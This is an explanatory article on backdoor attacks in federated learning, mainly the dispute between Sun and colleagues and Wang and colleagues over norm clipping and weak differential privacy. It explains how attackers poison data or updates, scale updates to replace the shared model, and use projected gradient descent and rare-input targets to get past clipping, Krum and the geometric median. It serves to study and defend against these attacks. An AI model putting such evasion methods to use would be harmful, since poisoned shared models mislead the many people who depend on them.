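# Does robustness to backdoors require robustness to adversarial examples? The dispute over norm clipping and weak differential privacy in federated learning

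## What are federated backdoors, norm clipping and weak differential privacy?

Federated learning trains one shared model on many devices, which keep their data and send a server only their changes to the model. An attacker who controls a device can use those changes to plant a backdoor, which makes the model err on inputs the attacker chose but work normally on others. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) reported that capping the size of each device's change and adding a little random noise weaken such attacks with almost no loss of accuracy. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) replied in *Attack of the Tails* that backdoors on rare inputs get past both measures. They also argued that robustness to backdoors implies robustness to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that fool a trained model. Achieving that robustness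 is an open problem.

### One round of federated averaging

The term *federated learning* and its basic algorithm, federated averaging, come from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, where the best data for training a keyboard model is the text people type, but that text includes private information such as passwords. Each participating device or organisation is called a client, and training runs in rounds.

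At round t the server holds the current model, which is a long list of numbers called weights, written wₜ. It picks a random set of clients and sends them wₜ. Each chosen client k trains the model on its own nₖ examples, going through them in small batches and nudging the weights each time in the direction that lowers the error. The client ends up with a local model and sends back the difference between that model and wₜ. This difference is its update, Δₖ. The server then averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more examples, and adds the result to the model:

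wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + η · (Σ nₖΔₖ) / (Σ nₖ)

Both sums run over the clients chosen in that round. The factor η is the server's learning rate. When η equals 1, the new model is the weighted average of the local models. The next round starts from wₜ₊₁ with a new set of clients.

McMahan and colleagues averaged the weights of two digit classifiers. The result was bad when the classifiers had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights and trained on different data, the average did better on the full training set than either classifier alone. Federated averaging resembles the second case because every client starts the round from the same wₜ.

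An attacker can easily join federated training because the operator can't vouch for every client. Sun and colleagues put a realistic phone deployment at ten million clients or more, with perhaps 100 to 1,000 taking part in each round. An unusual update doesn't prove that a client is malicious, because people have different photos and messages, which make honest updates differ a good deal too.

### Two kinds of backdoor

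A model's main task is its intended job, such as identifying what a picture shows, and its main-task accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary test data. An attacker planting a backdoor wants to preserve that accuracy, because a drop would reveal the attack. The backdoor success rate is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs that the model labels as the attacker wants. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) made an image classifier label green cars as birds and a word predictor finish chosen sentences with a chosen word.

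In a trigger backdoor, the model responds to a pattern that the attacker adds to an input when the model is in use. For example, the model might classify any picture containing a small patch of pixels as a bird. The attacker needs access to the training process and, later, to the input.

Other backdoors work on unmodified inputs. Bagdasaryan and colleagues called these semantic backdoors and thought them more dangerous. In their example, an attacker wants cars to mistake a certain advertisement for a stop sign. The attacker can't control what the cars' cameras record, but a semantic backdoor in the shared model makes every car misread the advertisement without any change to the image. Wang and colleagues narrowed the idea to inputs that are natural but rare. They defined an edge-case backdoor as one that targets a set of examples, each with probability at most p under the distribution of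 ordinary inputs, for some small p above zero. One of their backdoors made a classifier of everyday images label photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks.

Rarity matters because honest clients can undo a backdoor. If some of them hold correctly labelled images of green cars, their training pulls the model back towards the right label. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a backdoor on green cars faded faster than one on cars in front of striped walls, and suspected that green cars were closer to the data honest clients already had. Sun and colleagues also used natural inputs for their backdoor, training the model to read handwritten 7s from chosen writers as 1s. But 7s are common, and they let honest clients hold correctly labelled 7s from the same writers. The experimental disagreement between the two papers is therefore more about common and rare inputs than about triggers,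 though triggers do matter to the question about adversarial examples.

### False data, false updates and model replacement

An attacker who controls a client can cheat in two ways. In data poisoning, which Wang and colleagues call the black-box setting, the attacker gives the client false data, such as pictures of green cars labeled "bird", and lets the normal training program run. In model poisoning, their white-box setting, the attacker ignores the training program and sends whatever update suits the attack. Model poisoning is much stronger. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction task, with 80,000 participants, model poisoning reached a backdoor success rate of 50% with 8 compromised clients, while data poisoning needed 400.

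The gap comes from a trick called model replacement. Suppose that 30 clients take part in a round, all with the same amount of data, and that η is 1. Each update then counts for one thirtieth of the average. Suppose also that the model has nearly converged, so that the honest updates are small or cancel each other out. The attacker has trained a backdoored model w\* at a distance of 2 from the current model wₜ. (Distance here is the ordinary Euclidean length of the difference between the two lists of weights.) If the attacker sends w\* − wₜ as it stands, averaging divides it by 30 and the shared model moves by about 0.07, which is hardly anything. So the attacker multiplies it by 30 first:

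wₜ₊₁ ≈ wₜ + (1/30) · 30 · (w\* − wₜ) = w\*

One client has replaced the shared model with its own in a single round. When clients hold different numbers of examples, the multiplier needed for this is the total number of examples in the round divided by the product of η and the attacker's number of examples. The attacker may not know these figures, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that it can raise the multiplier round by round and watch the effect, and that smaller multipliers often work well enough.

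### What clipping does

A scaled update is long. The one in the example has length 60, while in Sun and colleagues' experiments 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2 in most rounds. Norm clipping uses this difference. The server sets a bound M and shrinks any longer update until its length is M, keeping its direction:

clipped Δₖ = Δₖ / max(1, ‖Δₖ‖ / M)

where ‖Δₖ‖ is the length of the update. With M = 3 the attacker's update shrinks from 60 to 3. After averaging it moves the model by 3/30, or 0.1, which is a twentieth of the way to w\*. In general one client among 30 equals moves the average by at most M/30, whatever it sends. (Sun and colleagues print their clipping rule as a plain sum of clipped updates, with no division by the number of clients. The bounds they quote in the text only make sense for an average.) Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, ran nearly this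 case on handwritten digits with 30 clients a round. A single client that multiplied its update by 30 planted a backdoor in one round, and a bound of 4 on the length of updates stopped it.

The server could also reject updates longer than M instead of clipping them. Sun and colleagues treat the two rules as equivalent because they assume that the attacker knows M and will stay within it. Such an attacker can do better than sending a scaled update and letting the server clip it. The usual method is projected gradient descent, in which the attacker alternates between training on the backdoor and pulling the weights back to within M/30 of wₜ, then multiplies the resulting update by 30. The submitted update has length at most M, and its backdoor has been trained to fit within that bound. Sun and colleagues grant that this may not be the best single-round attack, since an attacker might instead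 compute the worst update within the bound directly.

Norm clipping limits the size of each client's update in a single round, which seems to me the natural starting point for the disagreement.

In the running example, an attacker who pushes the model in the same direction in 20 rounds moves it the whole distance of 2 if no other client's updates oppose the push. Several attackers in each round would cover that distance in fewer rounds. Whether clipping works therefore depends on how often attackers take part and how strongly the honest clients' updates oppose theirs.

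A higher bound M lets the attacker submit larger updates, but a lower one also clips honest updates, which biases or slows training.

### What the noise is for

The second measure adds a random number, drawn from a Gaussian distribution, to every weight after clipping. Clipping is meant to shrink the attacker's influence, and the noise is meant to help mask what remains while preserving the changes that many honest clients agree on. The method comes from privacy research, where researchers add noise for a different purpose, to hide whether any given person's data went into the model.

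The standard for that job is differential privacy. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, applied it to whole users. Take two collections of training data, d and d′, that are the same except that one of them lacks all the examples of a single user. A randomised training procedure A has user-level (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

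Pr[A(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(d′) ∈ S] + δ

One client's presence changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. The factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 100 at ε = 4.6.

The definition covers backdoors because "the model has the backdoor" is one of the possible outcomes. If training without the attacker would produce the unwanted behaviour once in 10,000 runs, then with ε = 1 a single attacker can raise that rate to at most 2.7 in 10,000, plus δ. The guarantee weakens quickly as more attackers collude. With ten attackers, the factor grows from e to e¹⁰, about 22,000, so the bound on the probability exceeds 1 and no longer limits them.

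To get such a guarantee, McMahan and colleagues pick users at random, clip their updates, average them, and add noise in proportion to the most that one user can change the average. With a bound of M and 30 equal clients, this maximum is M/30, as before. The privacy lost in each round depends on the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to this maximum. With a ratio of 1 and a thousand users picked per round from a million, they calculate ε = 1.28 after 1,000 rounds. On a dataset of 763,430 users, they matched the accuracy of ordinary training at ε = 4.6, but needed roughly 60 times the computation.

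Weak differential privacy uses the clipping and noise of differential privacy without its privacy guarantee. Sun and colleagues wanted to stop attacks, not to protect privacy, so they added only as much noise as their experiments seemed to need and offered no rule for choosing the amount. It is not quite clear how much they added, because their text gives a variance of 0.025 while their figure gives a standard deviation of 0.025. A variance of 0.025 means about six times as much noise. With their bound of 5 and 30 clients, the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to the most one client can shift the average would be 0.15 using the figure's value, which is weak, and about 0.95 using the text's value, which is close to what McMahan and colleagues used for real privacy guarantees.

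Noise too small to give a meaningful formal privacy guarantee is also used outside the laboratory. According to *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), Google trained its text-selection models for Android with such noise and checked the models' privacy by experiment instead.

### Why the server may not read single updates

Much of the interest in these two measures comes from a constraint on the server, which exists because an update can reveal the data it was computed from. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, describe a keyboard model with a separate weight for each word in its vocabulary. Only the weights for words a person typed change, so anyone who reads the update can list those words.

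Their remedy is secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates and nothing else about them. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose all sums wrap around at 100, Ann holds 4, Ben holds 9, and their secret is 70. Ann sends 74. Ben sends 9 − 70, which wraps around to 39. The server can learn nothing from either number alone, but together they make 113, which wraps around to 13, the correct total. The full protocol does this for every weight and every pair of clients, and it can recover the total when some phones drop out halfway. Google's system paper, *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), notes that the server's computation grows with the square of the number of users, which in practice limited a group to hundreds of users. The system therefore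 ran the protocol in separate groups and added up the group totals.

This rules out any defence that inspects individual updates. The server cannot search for outliers or run a rule such as Krum, which keeps the update closest to the others. Bagdasaryan and colleagues stress that the server also cannot detect that a malicious update went into the sum or find out who sent it. The server can still add noise to the total. Clipping is harder, because honest clients can clip their own updates but a dishonest client will not, and the server cannot measure the length of an update it cannot read.

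A zero-knowledge proof gets around this by letting a client convince the server that its hidden update is no longer than M without revealing anything else. Lycklama and colleagues built a system that uses such proofs, but it has to abandon the sum when it detects cheating. *Armadillo* (Ma and colleagues, 2025) completes the sum anyway, in three rounds of messages, and malicious clients can only misreport their input within the permitted range, as they can under plain clipping.

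Google's new design for its Android keyboard avoids this problem. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones upload encrypted training data and the model is trained on the server side, inside secure hardware that the operator cannot look into. Clients no longer compute updates, so a malicious client has no update to multiply by 30, though it could still supply false data.

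### Adversarial examples

The dispute also concerns adversarial examples, which attack a model without interfering with its training. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes them as ordinary inputs with a small but deliberately worst-case change that leads a model to a wrong answer, often with high confidence. For example, after someone slightly alters the pixels of a panda photograph that a classifier had recognised, the classifier no longer classifies it as a panda. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) notes that the two pictures can look identical to the human eye. In symbols, for a model f, an input x with correct label y and a small limit r, an adversarial example is an input x + v with ‖v‖ ≤ r and f(x + v) ≠ y.

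Some researchers use the term "adversarial example" more broadly. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) counts any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake, however different it is from a normal one. Wang and colleagues need the narrow sense, which limits the size of the change, and also require the change to produce the particular label the attacker wants.

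Adversarial robustness means that a model gives the right answer for every change to its input within a stated set, for instance f(x + v) = y for all v with ‖v‖ ≤ r. This is a demanding property, because a model can withstand a million random changes of that size and still fail on one that an attacker worked out.

A backdoor attack changes a model's weights during training, whereas an adversarial example changes the input to a finished model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues wrote that adversarial examples exploit the existing boundaries between a model's classes, while backdoors move them. They added that a trigger backdoor is strictly weaker than an adversarial example, because the attacker must tamper with training and also alter the input, when altering the input might have been enough. An edge-case backdoor avoids this redundancy because it works on unaltered inputs.

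The two definitions don't imply that protection against one attack also protects against the other, so a link between them needs an argument. To support Wang and colleagues' claim, the argument has to show that if a small change to the input fools the model with its current weights, then a small change to the weights can fool the model on the original input.

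## Did clipping and noise stop backdoors at no cost in accuracy?

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping with noise before Sun and colleagues did, and found that settings strong enough to stop their own attack also greatly reduced main-task accuracy. Sun and colleagues then found settings that weakened a different attack, on a different task, with almost no loss of accuracy. Both results can be right, because clipping reduces accuracy very little when honest updates are much shorter than the updates an attacker needs, and the size of that gap differed considerably between the two experiments.

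### Word prediction with 50 attackers in a round

Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran their test on a next-word predictor trained on Reddit posts. The attacker chose the start of a sentence, such as "pasta from Astoria is", and tried to make the model suggest "delicious" next. The researchers took clipping and noise from McMahan and colleagues' work on private language models and raised the number of clients per round from 100 to 1,000 to match that work. They left out the privacy analysis because they only wanted to know how clipping and noise affected the attack.

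The attacker controlled 50 of the 1,000 clients in the round (5%). The server sends the clipping bound to every client, so the attacker knew it and scaled its updates to fit. In one set of runs, the researchers varied the bound and kept the noise at 0.01. In another, they kept the bound at 15 and raised the noise to as much as 0.1.

The attack worked very well on some sentences and badly on others. The noise experiment excluded five of the ten sentences because their backdoored models exceeded the bound of 15. With noise of 0.1, the backdoor success rate was still 25%, while the researchers put the best accuracy for word prediction generally at about 20%. Tighter bounds and heavier noise defeated the attack but also sharply reduced main-task accuracy. Clipping weakened the attack more than noise did.

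A rough estimate suggests why a bound of 15 left these attackers so much room. If all clients count equally, attackers can together move the average by at most their share of the round times the bound, which here is 5% of 15, or 0.75. In a separate experiment without the defence, Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured the length of the update needed to plant various endings, after the attacker had multiplied it by 80. The "delicious" update had length 53.3, so the backdoored model lay about 0.67 away from the shared one, a distance fifty attackers could cover in a single round. The more common ending "amazing" needed only 0.47, while the rare "palatable" needed 1.12, which is above the 0.75 limit. This fits the finding that some sentences survived clipping and others did not.

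### Handwritten 7s read as 1s

Sun and colleagues used a version of EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits sorted by writer, with 3,383 writers and roughly 100 images each. Each writer was one client. In each round the server picked 30 clients, and each client trained on its own images for five passes. The model was a small five-layer image classifier with two convolutional layers that detect local patterns such as strokes, a pooling layer that condenses their output, and two dense layers that classify the image.

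The attacker tried to make the model read certain writers' 7s as 1s, and did not need it to misread anyone else's. With 30 target writers, the backdoor covered about 300 images.

Honest clients had correctly labelled 7s, which helped the defence, and Sun and colleagues presented this as a departure from earlier work. In other ways the set-up helped the attacker, who knew the clipping bound and used a sample of ordinary training data to keep main-task accuracy up. The researchers granted that a real attacker might find such data hard to get.

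If the 30 target writers, who held the correct copies, took part as often as anyone else, a round would include 0.27 of them on average, or about one every four rounds. The attacker in the main experiments took part in every round. So the correct copies were used in training only occasionally, and much of the resistance to the backdoor probably came from the ordinary 7s that nearly every honest client was training on.

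The main experiments compared 113 attackers, or 3.3% of all clients, with 11 attackers, or 0.33%. Sun and colleagues tried two schedules for each group. Under random selection, 113 attackers give an average of one per round, but about 36% of rounds have none and about 26% have two or more. Under the fixed schedule, exactly one attacker appeared in every round for the larger group and in every tenth round for the smaller group. The results were similar, but the attack was slightly more effective under the fixed schedule, which the researchers used from then on.

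The backdoor's success depended largely on the share of attackers and declined as that share fell below 1%, whether the attacker could send updates of any length or only up to a bound of 10. Sun and colleagues concluded that a reasonably successful attack needs a large number of attackers. In a deployment of ten million phones, an attacker would have to compromise 100,000 to reach 1%.

That conclusion does not hold for every task. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached a 50% success rate on word prediction with eight clients, which were 0.01% of the total, or a hundredth of the 1% mark. Those clients' updates were not clipped, but neither were the attackers' updates in half of the digit experiments.

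With the norm bound at 10, Sun and colleagues found that the backdoor became harder to plant as they raised the number of target writers from 10 to 20, 30 and 50. They reasoned that with more targets, a model of fixed size has to fit more exceptions while still doing its main task, and honest clients hold more examples that contradict the attacker. A narrow backdoor is therefore easier to plant than a broad one, and Wang and colleagues later took this much further with edge-case backdoors.

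The experiment most relevant to the dispute put one attacker in every round and compared norm bounds of 3, 5 and 10. A bound of 5 was not enough by itself, but a bound of 3 mitigated the attack. It had almost no effect on the main task because, in most rounds, 90% of honest updates had norms below 2 and so were not clipped.

The margin between the bound that worked, 3, and the bound that failed, 5, was narrow. One attacker among 30 can move the average by 0.1 per round at a bound of 3 and by 0.17 at a bound of 5. A natural explanation is that honest clients pull the model back a little every round, so the backdoor builds up only when the attacker pushes harder than they do. Sun and colleagues did not test this. If it is right, the safe bound depends on the number of attackers. Two attackers per round could move the average by 0.2 at a bound of 3, more than the 0.17 that was enough for one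 attacker to succeed.

In their last experiment, Sun and colleagues reused the clipping bound of 5, which had failed to stop the backdoor on its own, and added Gaussian noise to every weight. The noise reduced the backdoor further. Their abstract reports that clipping and weak differential privacy work "without hurting the overall performance". In the body of the paper, they make a slightly weaker claim about noise, that it helps without hurting performance "much".

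### How weak was the privacy?

Sun and colleagues give the noise value of 0.025 as both a variance and a standard deviation, and whether the privacy was weak depends on which is correct.

Let r be the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to the most that one client can move the average. At a clipping bound of 5, that maximum is 0.167. If the server adds the noise to the average, r is 0.15 when 0.025 is the standard deviation and 0.95 when 0.025 is the variance (a standard deviation of 0.158).

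These ratios can be turned into a statement about privacy. Take a single round, and imagine an observer who knows every other client's update and sees the noisy average. That average favours "this client took part" over "this client did not" by some factor. With Gaussian noise, the logarithm of the factor is on average

1 / (2r²)

when the client did take part with an update of full length. For r = 0.95 this comes to 0.56, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.7. The observer learns rather little. For r = 0.15 it comes to 22, a factor of more than four billion, and the observer is practically certain.

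A full calculation would also include the number of rounds and the random choice of clients. Each additional round weakens privacy, while random selection strengthens it because outsiders don't know who took part. Each client here had about a 0.9% chance of being picked in a given round. That is nine times the chance in the example where McMahan and colleagues calculated ε = 1.28, so even the larger noise would have given less privacy than theirs over the same number of rounds.

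Later accounts help somewhat in choosing between the readings. Wang and colleagues describe weak differential privacy as Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation, added to the aggregated model, which agrees with the figure. But their introduction describes noise added to the local models before averaging. Averaging 30 independent noise terms shrinks the standard deviation by a factor of √30, which would make r only 0.03 or 0.17. Only one of the four combinations comes near the noise level used for real privacy guarantees.

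The accuracy results also count against the larger value, 0.158. TensorFlow's *Differential Privacy in TFF*, a tutorial that trains a model on the same EMNIST data with user-level differential privacy, warns of an inherent trade-off between utility and privacy. With only 30 clients a round, noise at r = 0.95 should have noticeably reduced accuracy. In a network with 100,000 weights, for example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.158 on each weight has a total length of about 50, while most honest updates were shorter than 2. At 0.025 the total length is about 8, which is still large but easier to reconcile with a model that kept nearly all its accuracy. The smaller value therefore seems the better guess, though the evidence is indirect.

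Sun and colleagues call differential privacy a mathematically rigorous way to defend against backdoors, and it is one when the noise is large enough. But if the noise is so small that one client can multiply the probability of an outcome by billions, the formal guarantee is useless as a defence. The case for weak differential privacy then rests entirely on the experimental results.

It is also unclear why so little noise should help. Independent noise on every weight has the same standard deviation along any direction, so it amounts to about 0.025 per round along the direction of the attack. The attacker can push by 0.167 in that direction, and its pushes add up over time, while random noise partly cancels out. The noise is therefore much too small to cancel the attack directly. It may instead disrupt the fine adjustments on which the backdoor relies. It would disrupt the main task too, but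 29 honest clients repair the main task in each round, whereas only one clipped update repairs the backdoor. Sun and colleagues offer no explanation, and without one it is hard to predict whether the same amount of noise would work on another model.

### Where the difference in cost comes from

The table compares the two tests. The largest joint push and the noise ratio are calculated from the published settings, assuming that clients have equal weight, the server adds the noise to the average, and the noise values are standard deviations.

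| | Bagdasaryan and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Next word, Reddit posts | Handwritten digits |
| Clients per round | 1,000 | 30 |
| Attackers per round | 50 (5%) | 1 (3.3%) |
| Clipping bound | 15 when varying the noise | 3, 5 and 10 |
| Largest joint push per round | 0.75 | 0.1, 0.17 and 0.33 |
| Noise on each weight | Up to 0.1 | 0.025, at bound 5 |
| Noise relative to one client's influence | 0.67 at noise 0.01, 6.7 at noise 0.1 | 0.15 |
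| Honest clients hold correct examples | No | Yes |

The bound probably accounts for most of the difference in cost. On the digits, a bound could sit above nearly all the honest updates and still be low enough to hold back a lone attacker. On word prediction, the bounds that stopped the attack also lowered main-task accuracy, so they must have been cutting into what honest clients had to contribute. Fifty attackers acting together made this worse. To hold them to the joint push of 0.1 that proved harmless on the digits, the server would have needed a bound of 2 instead of 15. (Lengths in two different networks are not strictly comparable, so this figure only indicates the direction.)

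The tasks also differ in how strongly honest clients resist the backdoor. Honest clients constantly supply the correct label for a 7, but "Pasta from Astoria is" has no correct ending, and someone who really writes about pasta in Astoria may well call it delicious. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also point out that 94% of the weights in their model belong to the representations of individual words. Of these, a client changes only the ones for words in its own text. If the trigger sentence is rare, honest training seldom changes the weights the backdoor depends on, so the backdoor persists.

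Even at the top of the range, where noise greatly reduced accuracy, a quarter of the attempts succeeded, so noise was a poor way to stop this attack. But those losses don't show that every useful amount of noise greatly reduces accuracy. A value of 0.1 is 6.7 times the most that one client could shift the average, whereas McMahan and colleagues needed ratios of only about 1 for privacy guarantees, which required more computation but didn't reduce accuracy.

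The two teams also judged success differently. Bagdasaryan and colleagues considered a backdoor dangerous if it worked for even one round, since someone may use the model in that round. In their defence tests, they let the attackers into a single round and measured the result. Sun and colleagues followed the model over many rounds and, when comparing different shares of attackers, plotted the running average of the backdoor success rate. This average would make a short-lived backdoor look mild, even though Bagdasaryan and colleagues would count it as serious.

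Neither team varied these factors one at a time, so we don't know exactly how much each contributed. The comparison does show that "no cost in accuracy" depends on the combination of task, bound and attacker.

### What Sun and colleagues left open

Sun and colleagues' main conclusion was that norm bounding "may be a valid defense for current backdoor attacks". They used one dataset and described the task as medium in scale. They released their code so that others could try new attacks and defences on it.

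The researchers gave no method for choosing the bound or the noise, and said that learning these values automatically was an open problem. This is a serious gap for an operator. The researchers knew that a bound of 3 worked and 5 did not because they had planted the backdoor themselves and could measure it. An operator doesn't know which inputs an attacker has chosen and sees only main-task accuracy. It could lower the bound until accuracy began to suffer, to get as much protection from clipping as accuracy allows. But it couldn't tell whether that bound was low enough to stop the backdoor, and on the word-prediction task it evidently wasn't.

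The attacker they tested computed each update as if the current round were the only one. They noted that an attacker who expects to return might do better by planning over several rounds within the same norm bound. They also left open how model size affects the defence. Other researchers had conjectured that backdoors use the spare capacity of a large network. If so, a defence that works on a five-layer digit-recognition network might do worse on a larger one.

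The experiments also tested a narrow range of backdoors. They varied how many writers the attacker targeted, but every backdoor involved 7s, a digit that honest clients saw in almost every round. The paper's list of open questions leaves out this limit.

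## Do the defences hold when a backdoor targets rare inputs?

The defences mostly fail against backdoors that target rare inputs if the attacker controls how its device trains. Wang and colleagues planted such backdoors despite norm clipping, and despite three more elaborate rules for combining updates. An attacker who could only change its device's data did less well, and two of those rules stopped it on an image task. Enough noise also stopped the backdoor, but it lowered accuracy on the main task.

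### What makes an input an edge case

An edge-case backdoor targets a p-edge-case set, in which every input x satisfies P(x) ≤ p, where P is the distribution of ordinary inputs and p is small but above zero. The definition does not restrict the labels, so the attacker can choose any wrong answer. Wang and colleagues exclude p = 0 because inputs that never occur are easier to detect than rare ones.

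For images, P has to be a density, because even an ordinary photograph has almost no chance of recurring pixel for pixel. The density measures how crowded the region around an input is. Wang and colleagues estimate it with a trained classifier. They run ordinary inputs through the classifier, record the outputs of a late layer, and fit one bell-shaped cluster per class to them. An input far from every cluster has low density. Handwritten 7s from old Swedish church records had far lower estimated density than ordinary test digits. Wang and colleagues do not say how small p must be for an input to count as an edge case.

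Targeting rare inputs helps the attacker because few or no honest clients hold correctly labelled copies, which would counteract the backdoor during training. The operator is also less likely to notice the backdoor, since test data drawn from ordinary inputs will contain few or none of the attacked inputs.

Dai and Li (2023), in *Chameleon*, tested this explanation with a backdoor that made a classifier label cars in front of striped walls as birds. They removed certain pictures from the honest clients' data and measured how long the backdoor lasted. It lasted much longer when honest clients had no other pictures of cars, and faded sooner when they had no pictures of birds. Removing other classes made very little difference. So other images of the same class help correct the error, even when honest clients hold none of the attacked images. This makes the Southwest Airlines backdoor more surprising,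 since honest clients had thousands of pictures of ordinary aeroplanes. Presumably the model represented the Southwest planes differently enough that the ordinary ones did not correct the error.

Lycklama and colleagues offer a further reason. A large network has to memorise some unusual examples to be accurate on them, and it learns planted examples in the same way. As an extreme test, they used images of random noise as the attacker's targets. Even with clipping, the model learned the attacker's labels for these images almost perfectly in under 100 rounds.

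### Five tasks and three levels of access

Wang and colleagues ran simulations on five datasets. They always started training from a model that already worked fairly well, which favours an attacker because honest updates are smaller by then.

| Dataset | Task | Clients | Clients per round | Accuracy at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small everyday images, 10 classes | 200 | 10 | 77.7% |
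| EMNIST | Handwritten digits | 3,383 | 30 | 88% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 1,000 | 10 | 69.0% |
| Sentiment140 | Positive or negative tweets | 1,948 | 10 | 75% |
| Reddit | Next word | 80,000 | 100 | 18.9% |

(For Reddit they give 100 clients a round in the main text and 10 in the appendix.)

For CIFAR-10, the backdoor task was to classify Southwest Airlines planes, which the dataset does not contain, as "truck". The attacker had 196 photographs of these planes, and another 49 were kept for testing. Each photograph was rotated to give four versions, so the backdoor success rate on this task is measured on 196 test images made from only 49 photographs. For EMNIST, the attacker had 66 handwritten 7s labelled "1". They came from ARDIS, a collection of digits that Swedish priests wrote in church records in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

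They gave the attacker three levels of access. At the lowest, the attacker can only poison data. At the next, it controls the training and keeps its model close to the shared one. At the highest, it also scales up its update, as in model replacement, while staying within the length the server allows.

### Which attacks got through

The main comparison covered CIFAR-10, EMNIST and Sentiment140, with a single attacker in every tenth round. Besides norm clipping and weak differential privacy, Wang and colleagues tested three rules that replace the plain average. Krum keeps only the update closest to the others, while Multi-Krum averages several such updates. The third rule takes the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. One far-off update can shift an average a long way but barely moves the geometric median.

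Attackers who controlled their own training got past all of these defences, whether or not they scaled up their updates. Krum made the attack stronger because it keeps a single update and discards the rest, so a malicious update that it selects replaces the whole model.

The attacker who could only change data had mixed results. Training on mislabelled planes produced a long update, because nothing in the normal training program kept it short. Krum and Multi-Krum rejected it as an outlier. Clipping shortened the update and the geometric median reduced its influence, which slowed the attack, but the backdoor still built up over repeated attacks. On the tweets, the attacker's update stood out less and got past Multi-Krum, though Krum still rejected it.

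Wang and colleagues list weak differential privacy among the defences that their attacks withstand. But when they tested different noise levels on CIFAR-10, the larger amounts of noise did defend against the backdoor. They objected that this noise also reduced accuracy, and reduced it even more for honest users with unusual data.

After a reviewer asked about another rule, the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values for each weight before averaging, the authors replied with a new test on the Southwest planes. The trimmed mean resisted the attack better than Krum or the geometric median had. The attack took about three times as many rounds, and its success rate was 35% after 1,500. Whether the defence failed depends on how long the operator trains, because a project that stopped after 500 rounds would have been much safer than one that trained indefinitely.

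### What made the attack weaker

In the default set-up, only the attacker held any of the rare examples. This is the best case for an attacker and somewhat artificial, since an input that real users will meet is probably already on a few of their devices. Wang and colleagues therefore also gave correctly labelled copies to some honest clients. In one version, about 2% of honest clients held half of the rare examples between them, and in another, about 5% held 90%. The attack weakened on all five tasks as the honest share grew, but it was still fairly strong with an even split.

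That last result surprised one reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper, who expected equal numbers of right and wrong labels to weaken the backdoor more. The reviewer suggested that the way the examples were spread among clients might explain it. According to the reply, the attacker in the CIFAR-10 experiment had 100 images, and five of the 200 honest clients had 20 each. With ten clients a round, one of those five would take part about every fourth round, while the attacker took part every tenth. But an average client in this simulation has 250 ordinary images, so the 20 rare ones were less than a tenth of its data and had only a small effect on its update. The attacker's training concentrated on the backdoor, so its 100 images had much more influence than the honest clients' 100.

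In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the backdoor took longer to build up when attacks were rarer, but it still did so gradually if training went on long enough. They varied the attacker's appearances from every round to every hundredth round. In separate runs, they put between 0.5% and 5% of all clients under the attacker's control and let the server pick clients at random. The result fits the account of rarity above, since the attacker loses little progress while it waits if honest clients' updates hardly weaken the backdoor between attacks.

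The percentages need careful reading, though, because these simulations are small. Half a percent of 200 clients is one device, while half a percent of the ten million phones in Sun and colleagues' example is 50,000. Each attacker also has less influence when more clients take part in a round. If clients are weighted equally and the clipping bound is 2, one attacker can move the model by up to 0.2 in a round of ten clients but by only 0.002 in a round of 1,000. An attacker who took part in every tenth round of a large deployment would therefore need far more rounds than these experiments ran, or many more devices.

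Smaller networks were harder to backdoor when Wang and colleagues used the data-only attack to test the effect of model size, which Sun and colleagues had left open. They halved and doubled the width of the CIFAR-10 network, and varied the size of the tweet classifier's internal representations from 25 to 200. The tweet classifier was easy to backdoor at sizes of 100 and above. Shrinking the network is not much of a defence, because it also lowers main-task accuracy. *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* (2023) reports a similar pattern with one data-only attacker taking part in every tenth round. Backdoors on CIFAR-10, including one that used the Southwest images, worked better on a large network than on a small one.

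### Why the two teams disagree about EMNIST

Sun and colleagues found that clipping stopped a backdoor on the EMNIST digit dataset, but Wang and colleagues found that it did not. Both used the same total number of clients and the same number per round, and both tried to make the model read 7s as 1s. The table lists the differences between their experiments. The largest push is calculated with all clients weighted equally.

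| | Sun and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked 7s | Ordinary 7s by chosen writers | 7s from Swedish church records |
| Images used for the backdoor | About 300 | 66 |
| Honest clients hold correct copies | Yes | No |
| Honest clients | Real writers | Simulated split of the data |
| Attacker takes part | Every round | Every tenth round |
| Clipping bound | 3 worked, 5 did not | 2 |
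| Largest push per attack | 0.1 at bound 3 | 0.07 |

Differences in clipping and attack frequency cannot explain the opposite conclusions, because both put Wang and colleagues' attacker at a disadvantage. Over ten rounds, Sun and colleagues' attacker could shift the average by a total of 1.0 under the clipping bound that stopped it. Wang and colleagues' attacker could shift it by only 0.07, about a fifteenth as much, and still succeeded.

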